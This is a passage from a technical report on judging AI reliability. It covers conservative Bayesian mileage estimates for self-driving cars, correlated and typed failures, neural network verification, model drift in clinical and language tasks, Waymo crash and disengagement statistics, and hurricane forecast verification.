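Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, a probability for every range of possible failure rates. Nobody has beliefs that detailed, so analysts usually pick a mathematically convenient curve. This does little harm when there are plenty of data, but when few or no failures have been observed, the shape of the curve can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, needs only the few statements that an assessor can defend. Many priors are compatible with those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

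Zhao and colleagues applied it to deaths per mile. Let p be the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and suppose the developers aimed for a rate ε a hundred times lower. Before any road test, the assessor is 90% confident (θ = 0.9) that they achieved it, perhaps because of a well-verified safety subsystem. She wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than p.

The worst prior compatible with her statement puts the 90% exactly at ε, the highest rate it allows. It puts the other 10% just above p, because of all the cars that are too dangerous, those are the most likely to produce a clean record. After n miles without a death, her confidence is at least

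θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. She starts at 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough, and 95% confidence means 19 to 1. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by about e^(p − ε), so the number of miles she needs is

n ≈ ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million

That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, would need 476 million miles.

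The method is conservative wherever the assessor has not stated a belief, but it does not test the beliefs she states. Being 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a very strong belief, and the 69 million miles only raise her confidence from 90% to 95%. A critic should first examine the verification work behind the 90%. The method makes this easy because the belief is a single explicit number rather than a property of a curve.

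The conservative method also has limits that an ordinary prior can hide. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the death rate is below ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe it could be lower. To claim a rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, the conservative method requires about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion for the classical method.

Assessors can't reuse the worst prior from one calculation in another, because the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is not generally the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues found that swapping the two produced overly optimistic results, even though each prior came from a conservative calculation.

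### When failures come in clusters

All the calculations so far treat trials as independent. This is doubtful for a car, since sudden fog might cause a string of mistakes within a few miles, while a month of fine weather might pass without any. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how even a slight doubt about independence on the assessor's part affects conservative confidence.

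One model has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure x and the probability that one failure is followed by another. If the second probability is 1, the outcome of the first test determines all the rest. A system with x = 0.0002 then has a 99.98% chance of passing every test, however many there are, and a million passed tests are no more informative than one.

Salako and Zhao worked through an example with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, taken from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Their imaginary assessors began 60% to 83% confident that the system met the target, and gave a 5% chance that failures cluster. As the system passed more tests, conservative confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. Even a good system would eventually fail if its tests were independent, so an extremely long run without failures begins to suggest that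 outcomes are clustered or that the tests were too easy.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the analysis to records that contain failures. They found that, in some cases, passing every test justified less confidence in a system than failing a few. They also found that good results will eventually lower an assessor's confidence unless it starts high enough.

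A sensible regulator would not mark a system down just because it never failed. The results that point that way are worst cases, which arise because the assessor has not ruled out an extreme form of dependence between tests. Preliminary results mentioned by Salako and Zhao suggest that the gap is also smaller when the assessor has some confidence that the software contains no faults at all. In practice, a developer gains more from showing that the tests differ from one another than from repeating them.

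### Claims about a system that has changed

Developers update learned algorithms often and move them to new places. Existing practice tends either to carry over the old version's whole record or to discard it. Zhao and colleagues analysed the cases in between by also using the assessor's confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, or that the same car is at least as safe in a new city.

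Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death, as its original assessment required, and the assessor wants the same 95% confidence after the change.

| Confidence that the change did no harm | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If an assessor is 80% confident that the changed car is no worse than its predecessor, the changed car needs more testing than the 69 million miles that the original needed from scratch. This is because the original's assessment started from a stronger belief, a 90% chance that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver. If the evidence for that belief applies equally to the changed car, the assessor should say so and use it, but it may not apply after retraining.

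If the assessor has any doubt about the change, the conservative calculation eventually requires more miles of driving from the new version as the old version's record grows. This is because a very long record may show that the old version was exceptionally safe, and therefore difficult to match.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers how to assess a car when its surroundings change but the car does not. Its method combines miles from the new area with a weighted share of the earlier miles, so an assessor might count 100 million old miles as 30 million. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the assessor can justify that weight. Bishop and colleagues propose releasing a system in stages. A small fleet limits the harm while confidence is low, and a clean record then justifies a larger fleet.

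Zhao and colleagues advise against judging safety by extrapolating from a falling number of disengagements, the occasions when a test car drops out of autonomous mode. The count depends on the human supervisor, who may take over needlessly or fail to notice a danger. Better software may also make supervisors less attentive, and the count would then fall because they miss more dangers. Even a genuine trend may not continue after the latest update, which might have made the car much worse. The forecast would not reflect that until the next failure.

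### Records that leave out the type of failure

Many records show that a system failed but not how. For example, a monitor that watches a car's planned route and intervenes when it detects danger can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares assessors who know which type of failure occurred with assessors who know only the total number of failures.

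If there have been no failures, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the record includes types. After a single failure, the numbers differ. In one example, the monitor failed after about 900 billion correct decisions. Using a record without types, the assessor would conclude that roughly 10 billion further correct decisions were enough to restore her confidence. Using a record with types, she would need about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many.

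The reason lies in the probability of the record. With n decisions and one failure of unknown type, it is proportional to

(P + Q)(1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻¹

If the record shows a missed danger, it is proportional to

Q(1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻¹

A good monitor might have a tiny probability P of raising a false alarm and a practically zero probability Q of missing a danger. A false alarm is therefore consistent with the monitor being good, but a missed danger is strong evidence that it is not. If the assessor cannot rule out that Q is zero for a good monitor, no finite number of correct decisions after a missed danger will restore her confidence.

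The assessor with the coarse record used a conservative method, but her claim was far too optimistic. The method guarantees the least favourable conclusion from the evidence it is given, and her evidence did not include the types of failure. Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the result for every possible breakdown of the failures into types and using the lowest. The largest gaps they report are again worst cases, and shrink if the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of failure. Recording the type from the start is still better, since analysts may be unable to reconstruct it later.

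### Operational profiles and local robustness

A single failure rate conceals a lot of variation, because systems find some inputs harder than others. An operational profile records how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If wᵢ is the share of inputs of kind i, and pᵢ is the system's probability of failing on them, the overall failure probability is

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Suppose a car's vision system fails on 1 in 100,000 images in good weather and 1 in 1,000 in heavy rain. If 10% of images are taken in heavy rain, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 in 10,000. If the car moves to a city where that share is 30%, the rate almost triples to 3.1 in 10,000, although the software has not changed.

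*CUBICS* (2026) uses this kind of model for the safety-relevant learned parts of a system, with a separate failure probability for each situation. It credits the basic idea to the software engineer John Musa, who based reliability assessment on a numerical description of expected use. Later researchers allowed for uncertainty and drift in that description.

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have adapted the approach to deep learning by dividing the space of possible inputs into cells, which serve as the kinds of input. Each cell is small enough that everything inside it should get the same label. The weight wᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i, which they estimate from data on real use. For pᵢ they use local robustness, the extent to which a network keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. They take an input with a known label in each cell, generate many slight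 variations of it and count how many the network gets wrong.

The cell model makes much better use of each labelled example than an ordinary test set does. If a network labels a picture of a stop sign correctly but gets 2% of the picture's near-copies wrong, the cell model counts those errors, while an ordinary test on the original picture would miss them. Unlike a plain robustness score, the cell model also gives little weight to fragile regions where real inputs seldom fall.

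The main difficulty is the number of cells. Splitting each of 1,000 pixels into just dark and light produces 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so nearly all will be empty in any dataset. Researchers have to compress the images first or examine only a sample of cells, and either step adds uncertainty. The profile is also least certain for rare inputs, which are likely to cause many of the remaining failures in a system that performs well overall. Adding slight variations of known pictures does not make up for missing kinds of scene that nobody has collected.

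### Accelerated testing

Engineers often test hardware under extra stress. They might run a component hot for a few weeks and use a known relation between temperature and wear to estimate its life at normal temperatures. Software has no general equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from an excess of some identifiable stress, so surviving a harsh test does not guarantee good behaviour under ordinary conditions.

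For self-driving cars, testers can instead skip the uneventful miles. Suppose another car cuts in at close range once every 10,000 miles, and the developers want to show that cut-ins cause at most one failure per million miles. The car may then fail on at most 1 in 100 cut-ins. By the 3/n rule, 300 cut-ins without a failure would be enough to show this. A car would have to drive about 3 million miles on the road to meet that many, but testers can stage them on a track or in a simulator in days.

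The general technique is importance sampling. If a situation x has probability f(x) in real traffic and g(x) in the test, each failure in that situation counts with weight f(x)/g(x). Failures in situations that the testers made more common than in real traffic therefore count for less, and the weighted average estimates the failure rate in real traffic.

The estimate depends on knowing how often cut-ins occur in real driving. If they happen once every 1,000 miles, the same 300 failure-free trials support only a claim of at most one failure per 100,000 miles. A simulator must also reproduce the relevant conditions, including how other drivers react. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument that scenario-based testing still needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how far to trust the simulation. Most importantly, the 300 trials cover only cut-ins.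 A dangerous combination of conditions that the testers never thought of gets no trials, though ordinary driving might eventually have produced it.

### What proofs about neural networks cover

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot. For neural networks, researchers most often try to prove a strict form of local robustness. Given an input x₀ and a small number ε, they try to show that the network gives the same label to every input that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each component.

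Many verification tools work by pushing ranges through the network. Take a very small one with two inputs and the output

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.45, and we want to prove that y is always positive. The first term lies between 0.45 and 0.8, and the second between 0.2 and 0.55. Subtracting the ranges shows only that y lies between −0.1 and 0.6, so the proof fails. But y is in fact always positive here, because both terms are positive throughout this region and y therefore simplifies to 1 − 2x₂, which is never below 0.1. The quick method missed this because it treated the two terms as if they could vary independently, although they share the same inputs.

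Exact methods avoid this by handling the case where each "max" is zero separately from the case where it is positive. The number of cases can double with each additional "max", so these methods become very slow on large networks. Developers can get exact answers for small networks, but for larger ones they have to accept cautious answers that are often inconclusive.

Even a proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to the chosen ones, and it shows that the label stays the same, not that the label is correct. A network could be proved robust around an image of a pedestrian that it labels a lamp post. Proving that a network always recognises pedestrians would require a mathematical definition of which images contain one, and no adequate definition exists. Proofs are more informative when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties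 of small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The networks' five inputs included the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini raised a more general problem long before anyone tried this on modern networks. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real ones may differ. Better tools can reduce errors in the proof, but not this mismatch. The collision-avoidance proofs, for instance, don't cover a sensor that gives the wrong distance. A proof can still support a reliability claim, especially when it concerns a simple safety subsystem. It can justify a higher prior belief, which the assessor can then combine with the system's operating record.

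### Assumptions behind the numbers

The statistical methods treat prior belief differently, but they all need representative inputs, an unchanged system and correctly judged outcomes. If any of these conditions isn't met, the analysis has to account for it explicitly.

Test inputs are representative if each kind occurs about as often in the test as it will in use. If they are not representative, 30,000 trials without a failure show how reliable the system was in the test, but not how reliable it will be in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one site to the other. Operational profiles make this conversion possible to some extent, provided that the tests cover every kind of input and it is known how often each kind occurs at the new site.

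The second assumption is that the system in use is the one that was tested. Salako and Muhammad say their results hold only between significant changes to the software or its surroundings. If developers retrain a learned algorithm every few months, its clean record may never grow long enough to support a strong claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a fixed safety subsystem prevents nearly all accidents, the accident rate may stay roughly constant while the learned parts change. They offer this only as a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different mistakes, and the subsystem may be worse at catching the new ones.

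Errors in judging outcomes change the bound on the failure rate. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, n trials with no recorded failures support a bound of 6/n rather than 3/n. Some outcomes are hard to judge even for careful reviewers. If a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts can simulate what would have happened without the braking, but the result depends on how they model the other drivers.

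The sepsis program has the same problem once doctors act on its alerts. A patient who gets antibiotics early may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the hospital would then record a correct alert as a false alarm.

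## How well do AI systems hold up over years of use?

The sepsis program can become less accurate over time even if nobody changes it. It will give the same score for the same measurements in five years as it does today, but the patients, the hospital and the meaning of the measurements may have changed. Researchers have estimated how much accuracy models lose this way by testing them on data from later years. For self-driving cars and hurricane forecasts, there are also public records of performance in real use.

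### Why a fixed model can get worse

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) separates three kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. If a hospital opens a cancer ward and its sepsis program has always done worse on cancer patients, the program's overall error rate will rise. In label shift, some answers become more or less common. At an alert threshold of 9, about 11% of the visits flagged at Mass General Brigham involved sepsis. If sepsis became half as common and nothing else changed, that share would drop to about 6%, and doctors would see twice as many false alarms for each real case. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, for example because the authorities have revised the definition of sepsis.

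One event can cause more than one kind of drift. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict suicide attempts from hospital records. During the study period, American hospitals moved to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes. The models used those codes as inputs, and the researchers also used them to identify who had attempted suicide, so the change could affect both the inputs and the recorded outcomes. The COVID-19 pandemic was another shock, since it may have changed what puts people at risk of attempting suicide.

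Using a model can also change the data it is later retrained on. If a sepsis program's alerts led doctors to give antibiotics early, some patients with alarming measurements would never develop sepsis. A program retrained on their records could learn to rate those measurements as harmless, much as the pneumonia network learned to rate asthmatic patients as low-risk.

Language models may be changing the text that people write. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models predicted new scientific papers. The papers became sharply more predictable around March 2024, when ChatGPT use was at a peak, and the researchers suggest that people had begun to write more like the models. Their main evidence is the timing, and some scientists may instead have had ChatGPT write for them. In either case, the text available for training later models now depends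 partly on earlier ones.

Finally, the system around the model can change without any action by its users. A provider may replace the language model behind a service, or a laboratory may report its results in a new format. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and the technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed. They recommend that engineers document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. Updates often improve a system. They also happen on a definite date, so users who hear about them know when to test again, whereas drift occurs without any announcement.

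### Training at one date and testing at another

If a model trained on one year's data scores worse on data from later years, it may be out of date, or the later cases may be harder for any model. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* by keeping the test period fixed and varying the age of the training data. They compared each model with one trained on data from the test period, and kept the amount of training data roughly constant.

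Their temporal degradation score summarises the results in one number. Let S(t′→t) be the score of a model trained on data from period t′ and tested on period t. Then

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

where sign(t′ − t) is −1 if the training data are older than the test data and +1 if they are newer. Suppose the test year is 2018. A model trained on 2018 data scores 80, one trained on 2017 data scores 72, and one trained on 2019 data scores 71. The values of D for training years 2017, 2018 and 2019 are −8, 0 and 9. The best straight line through them has a slope of 8.5, so a year's mismatch costs about 8.5 points. The temporal degradation score is the average of these slopes over all the test periods. Without the sign, the three values would be 8, 0 and 9, a V shape that no straight line could fit.

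Luu and colleagues calculated the score for eight tasks, using the language model GPT-2. For most tasks the unit is F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. For summaries it is Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary.

| Task | Points lost per time step |
|---|---|
| Identify a politician's party from a tweet | 7.72 |
| Identify the publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
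| Summarise a news article | 1.38 |
| Identify how a news article frames its subject | 0.98 |
| Classify a name in a tweet as a person, place or organisation | 0.96 |
| Predict the star rating of a review on Yelp | 0.26 |

How the researchers divided each dataset into periods affects the scores, so small differences between tasks mean little, but large ones are hard to dismiss. The language of restaurant reviews changed slowly, whereas politicians tweeted about whatever was in the news.

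On the party task, a model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on other tweets from that year but only 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about what guessing would achieve. A model trained on tweets from 2020 scored 78.0 on the same 2020 test. By that comparison, about 13 points of the 43-point fall reflect a harder test, and about 30 reflect the age of the training data. The balance of the parties also reversed, from more than two Republican tweets for every Democratic one in 2015 to the opposite by 2020.

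Luu and colleagues also trained the 2015 model further on tweets from 2020, without labels showing which party had written them. Its score rose only from 48.4 to 50.8. Recent text is easy to collect, but the old model mainly needed recent text with those labels.

### The most accurate models can decay fastest

Holzinger and Colletti arranged their tests in a grid they call a temporal drift matrix. Each row is a model trained on all the data up to a certain date, and each column is a test period. They define decay as the average score on the period where training ended minus the average score on later periods.

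One of Holzinger and Colletti's datasets contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to classify each student as male or female. The best convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local features, were about 93% accurate on portraits from the period where their training data ended and 79% accurate on later ones. A small network with no built-in information about how pixels are arranged fell from 69% to 62%. The most accurate models therefore lost about twice as many percentage points. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that these models had learned fine details that separate the sexes within an era, which change with hairstyles, clothes and photographic quality.

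The researchers advise considering how long a model will run before retraining as well as its initial accuracy. Steep decay alone is no reason to reject the convolutional networks, though, because they were still 17 points better on average in later periods. Their advantage disappeared only at the longest gaps, where every model was close to guessing. On Amazon reviews, the models that process words in context made the smallest errors at first, but then lost most of their lead over a simpler model that ignored word order. On scientific abstracts, the different types of trained network started within about a point of one another, and each lost roughly three points of AUROC. The models also differed in size, and the researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance, so the results for broad types of model are more reliable than any exact ranking.

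Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked language models to predict events, such as a president's approval rating on a certain date. Within the GPT, Claude and Gemini series, newer versions were more accurate but declined faster on events after their release. The study tested models from 2024, and the correlation between accuracy and decline does not show that one causes the other. A model that starts near chance also has little room to decline.

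### Clinical models after two and eight years

Xiong and colleagues provide some of the most relevant figures for a hospital. They used records of mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, the same hospital group that tested the sepsis program, to predict suicide attempts within a year. They trained models for each year from 2010 to 2020 and tested them on later years as well as their own. To measure ageing, they compared an old model with a new one on the same patients:

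A(Δ) = average over t of (AUROC_new − AUROC_old) / (AUROC_new − 0.5)

The new model comes from the test year t, and the old one from Δ years earlier. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the formula gives the share of the new model's advantage over chance that the old one has lost. If the new model has an AUROC of 0.80 and the loss is 12%, the old one's AUROC is about 0.76.

| Method | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
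|---|---|---|
| Train on all years so far | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Train on the current year and borrow from similar past years (TransGLM) | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Guard against the worst mixture of past years (Maximin) | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Guard against the worst plausible mixture (ADAPT) | 2.6% | 7.7% |

Models trained on a single year lost more than 17% of their performance after eight years. Maximin declined most slowly over the same period, but mainly because it was so conservative that it had little accuracy to lose. In its worst year, a new Maximin model had an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.833 for ADAPT. A buyer who chose a model by its rate of decline would have picked the one that was least accurate when new.

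ADAPT, the researchers' own method, fits a separate model to each past year and to the current one, then forms weighted mixtures of them. It discards mixtures that do badly on current patients and chooses a model that performs as well as possible under the worst remaining mixture. This works if the future resembles some blend of the past and present. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would require other measures.

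These averages also hide sudden drops. On patients from 2020, the TransGLM model trained for 2016 had an AUROC of 0.850, while the one trained for 2015 had 0.833. The researchers describe a systemic shift in the records around 2016. Dividing the eight-year loss by eight would therefore be a poor way for a hospital to predict its yearly loss, because the loss over the next five years depends heavily on whether another such shift occurs. AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model's stated probabilities could become too high or too low without changing its AUROC.

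When Xiong and colleagues applied the models to patients at Duke University's health system, TransGLM's eight-year loss rose from 18.0% to 24.8%, while ADAPT's two-year loss barely changed.

### Can developers prepare a model for the future?

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, asked more generally whether past data are enough to build a model that will do well on future data. They first showed the cost of doing nothing. A language model trained on news in January 2012 and then left alone had about 30% higher perplexity on later months than one they updated monthly. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.)

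They then tried to anticipate the changes. Each time new data arrived they updated the model and saved its parameters, which gave them a series of snapshots. One approach averaged the snapshots. Another extended the direction in which the parameters had been moving:

θ_future ≈ θ_now + α (θ_now − θ_before) / Δt

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, Δt is the time between two snapshots, and α sets the step size. The researchers chose α using only data that would have been available at the time. They tested these methods and several established ones on six tasks, looking twelve months ahead for news text, six years ahead for satellite images and scientific papers, and ten years ahead for yearbook portraits.

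No method consistently did better than using the latest model. Shrinking all its parameters slightly towards zero helped on news text, perhaps by making the model less overconfident, but did not help reliably elsewhere. Extrapolation did worse than the latest model. Madaan and colleagues then used future data to find the best value of α, which was often small and sometimes negative, meaning the parameters should have moved backwards.

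Part of the problem is that many different sets of parameters can make a neural network behave identically, so changes in the parameters over time may have little to do with how the world is changing. In an artificial example where the truth followed a smooth curve, extrapolation worked well for a simple linear model and badly for a neural network. This may help explain why ADAPT, which Xiong and colleagues applied to simple regression models, had more success. ADAPT also relies on an explicit assumption about the future. Madaan and colleagues conclude that any method will need some assumption about how the data change, since the future could otherwise be arbitrarily different from the past.

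### Old data and overused tests

A model may do worse on new data because its original score was too high, rather than because it has become less accurate over time. If researchers use the same public test for years and keep whatever scores best, they can end up with models that suit that particular test, a problem called adaptive overfitting. A new test would then reveal a weakness that the models had from the start.

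In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) tried to separate the two explanations. The CoNLL-2003 dataset consists of Reuters articles from 1996 and 1997 in which people have marked the names of persons, places and organisations. Researchers had used it for almost twenty years to train and compare programs. Liu and Ritter built a matching test from Reuters articles published on 5–7 December 2020. They then ran more than twenty models, all trained on the original articles, on both the original test and the new one.

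Each additional point on the old test went with about 2.7 additional points on the new one, whereas the gains should have shrunk if developers had merely been adapting to the old test. Liu and Ritter also shuffled the original articles and divided them again into training and test sets. Most models did slightly better after the shuffle, although a model that owed its score to the old test should have done worse. They made only one new division, which may have been an easy one. Still, both results suggest that overuse of the test was not the main problem.

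The worst model lost 20% of its F1 score on the 2020 articles, while several, including the large version of RoBERTa, scored slightly higher than on the 1996 test. Most of the models had learned about language from a much larger collection of unmarked text before learning to mark names, and the age of that text made a difference. ELMo, an older type of language model, lost 5.7% when its background text came from about 2007–2011 but only 1.4% when it came from 2016–2019, even though the marked examples were equally old in both cases.

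Luu and colleagues had found the opposite for politicians' tweets, where newer background text hardly helped and newer labelled examples were essential. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A person's name is still a person's name 24 years later, so a model that identifies names mainly has to learn new names and subjects, whereas the features that mark a tweet as Republican can change within one term of office.

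### Disengagements of self-driving cars

In these experiments, researchers deliberately left the models unchanged. Companies that run self-driving cars keep updating the software, so their records show how well a system holds up with maintenance.

California has companies that test such cars report each disengagement, an exit from autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of these at four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars drove about 2.7 million miles in that time and Zoox's only about 100,000, so the researchers allowed for distance by modelling each company's expected number of disengagements in month t as

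miles driven in month t × exp(α + βt)

The slope β shows how the rate per mile changes from month to month, and a negative slope means improvement.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope β | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

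Waymo's slope implies its rate fell by about 2% a month, or 22% a year. The ordinary calculation gives a standard error of 0.011, so the slope is almost two standard errors from zero, close to the usual threshold for treating a trend as real.

That calculation assumes that disengagements are independent. If they were, the variance of the monthly counts around the trend would equal their mean, but Waymo's counts had about twice that variance. Bad weather or a difficult new route, for example, could cause many disengagements in one month and few in the next. Ten disengagements with a shared cause provide less information about the trend than ten independent ones. To allow for this, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, the ratio of the actual variance to the assumed one, which gave 0.016.

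After the correction, Waymo's slope is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The data are compatible with anything from a near-halving of the rate over a year to a rise of about 13%. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's record justified continued monitoring but not a report of progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained after the same correction.

Even a clear trend would not establish its cause, because the companies may have changed their fleets or moved to easier roads. The correction widens the margin of error but does not explain the extra variation. The counts also depend on how readily the human supervisors take over.

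### Waymo's crash record

Crashes are closer to what passengers and pedestrians care about. Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
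| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes in the most serious category, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's advantage was greatest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. It was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

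Waymo says that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists, and the human benchmark depends on several judgements. Companies like Waymo must report even minor contact, while many human crashes never reach the police. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported, but makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags. It leaves motorways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmarks were 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

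These reservations could change the size of the advantage, but their effect would have to be very large to eliminate it. A more important limit is that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), so the record is not evidence about unmapped country roads. The total distance is now close to the 275 million miles without a death in RAND's calculation, but Waymo's most serious category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not give a separate death rate.

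The published totals are cumulative, so they are also slow to show a decline. In its previous release, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% over more than 220 million miles through March. The new figures are almost identical, but about four-fifths of the miles they cover were already in that release. If the reduction in injury crashes had slipped to 70% in the latest quarter, the total would have moved by only about two points. Separate figures for each quarter or software version would show more clearly whether the cars are getting better or worse.

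### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters have measured their errors for much longer. The National Hurricane Center (2026), which issues the official American forecasts, publishes the errors of its individual Atlantic forecasts since 1970. A track forecast gives the position of a storm's centre after a certain number of hours, and its error is the distance to the actual position. An intensity forecast gives the storm's maximum wind speed, and its error is the difference from the observed speed. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, checks its model's predictions at 12-hour intervals up to seven days ahead (*Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*).

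Some storms are much harder to forecast than others, so a small average error may just mean an easy year. The Center therefore lists its errors beside those of two simple statistical models, CLIPER5 for track and Decay-SHIFOR5 for intensity, on the same cases. These extrapolate from a storm's recent behaviour and from what past storms did. A forecast has skill if it beats them:

skill = (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

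*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) records three Atlantic hurricanes that reached Category 5, the highest category. Only the 2005 season had more. According to ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting* (2026), the official track errors in 2025 were below the recent five-year average at every time range, but the intensity errors were well above normal, largely because so many storms strengthened rapidly. The storms had become harder to predict, but someone who looked only at the intensity errors might have concluded that the forecasters had become worse.

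Google DeepMind's hurricane model, a learned algorithm, was the best at predicting storm tracks that year. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it and an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts both had lower average track errors than the official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific. But the European model had practically no skill at predicting intensity, so its success with tracks did not indicate how well it would do on this closely related task.

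Weak steering winds made the track of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, hard to predict. NOAA, the Center's parent agency, rated DeepMind's model in its slides as comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast and considerably better than every other individual model. The official forecast was a demanding standard because the human forecasters could see the models' output.

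DeepMind's hurricane model has kept its lead in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, through 6 September, the model's average track error for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific was lower than that of the official forecast and all other publicly available models.

Two seasons are still a short record, even though they include many forecasts. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*, count 347 official Atlantic forecasts in one year. Forecasters issue a new one for each storm every six hours, so many of the 347 are for the same storm. A model that gets the winds around that storm wrong may make a dozen bad forecasts in a row, so errors cluster, as Waymo's disengagements do. A year with few storms, or unusual ones, could change the ranking.

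### Conditions for a useful record

Hurricane forecasting provides better evidence about a learned algorithm's performance over time than almost any other use. Cases are frequent, and the outcome of each forecast is known within days. The public baseline lets anyone check whether errors grew because the model got worse or because the season was harder to forecast. Forecasts may prompt people to evacuate, but they do not affect the storm's path, so using the model does not distort the record of its accuracy.

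The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) also describes how forecasters thoroughly verified the new models before letting any AI tool influence operational decisions. During the 2025 season, as forecasters gained experience, they began to use the models' output as guidance.

A program that predicts sepsis can be tested on many cases, and most outcomes are known within days or weeks. But official definitions of sepsis classify some patients differently, and treatment can prevent the outcome that the program predicted. Hospitals also have no shared, public baseline for telling whether a winter of poor results was due to the program. They could create one by running a simple, fixed score on the same patients every month and publishing both sets of results. If both became less accurate, the patients or the records had probably changed, but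 if only the program did, the hospital would know to check the program first.

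## How can a loss of reliability be noticed in use?

A hospital that compares its sepsis program every month with a simple fixed score still has to collect the results and decide how large a difference calls for action. For this kind of monitoring, staff log each case, compare recent inputs with those from a reference period, establish the correct answer for a sample of cases, track the error rate, and act when it passes a limit they chose in advance.

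### Logging each case

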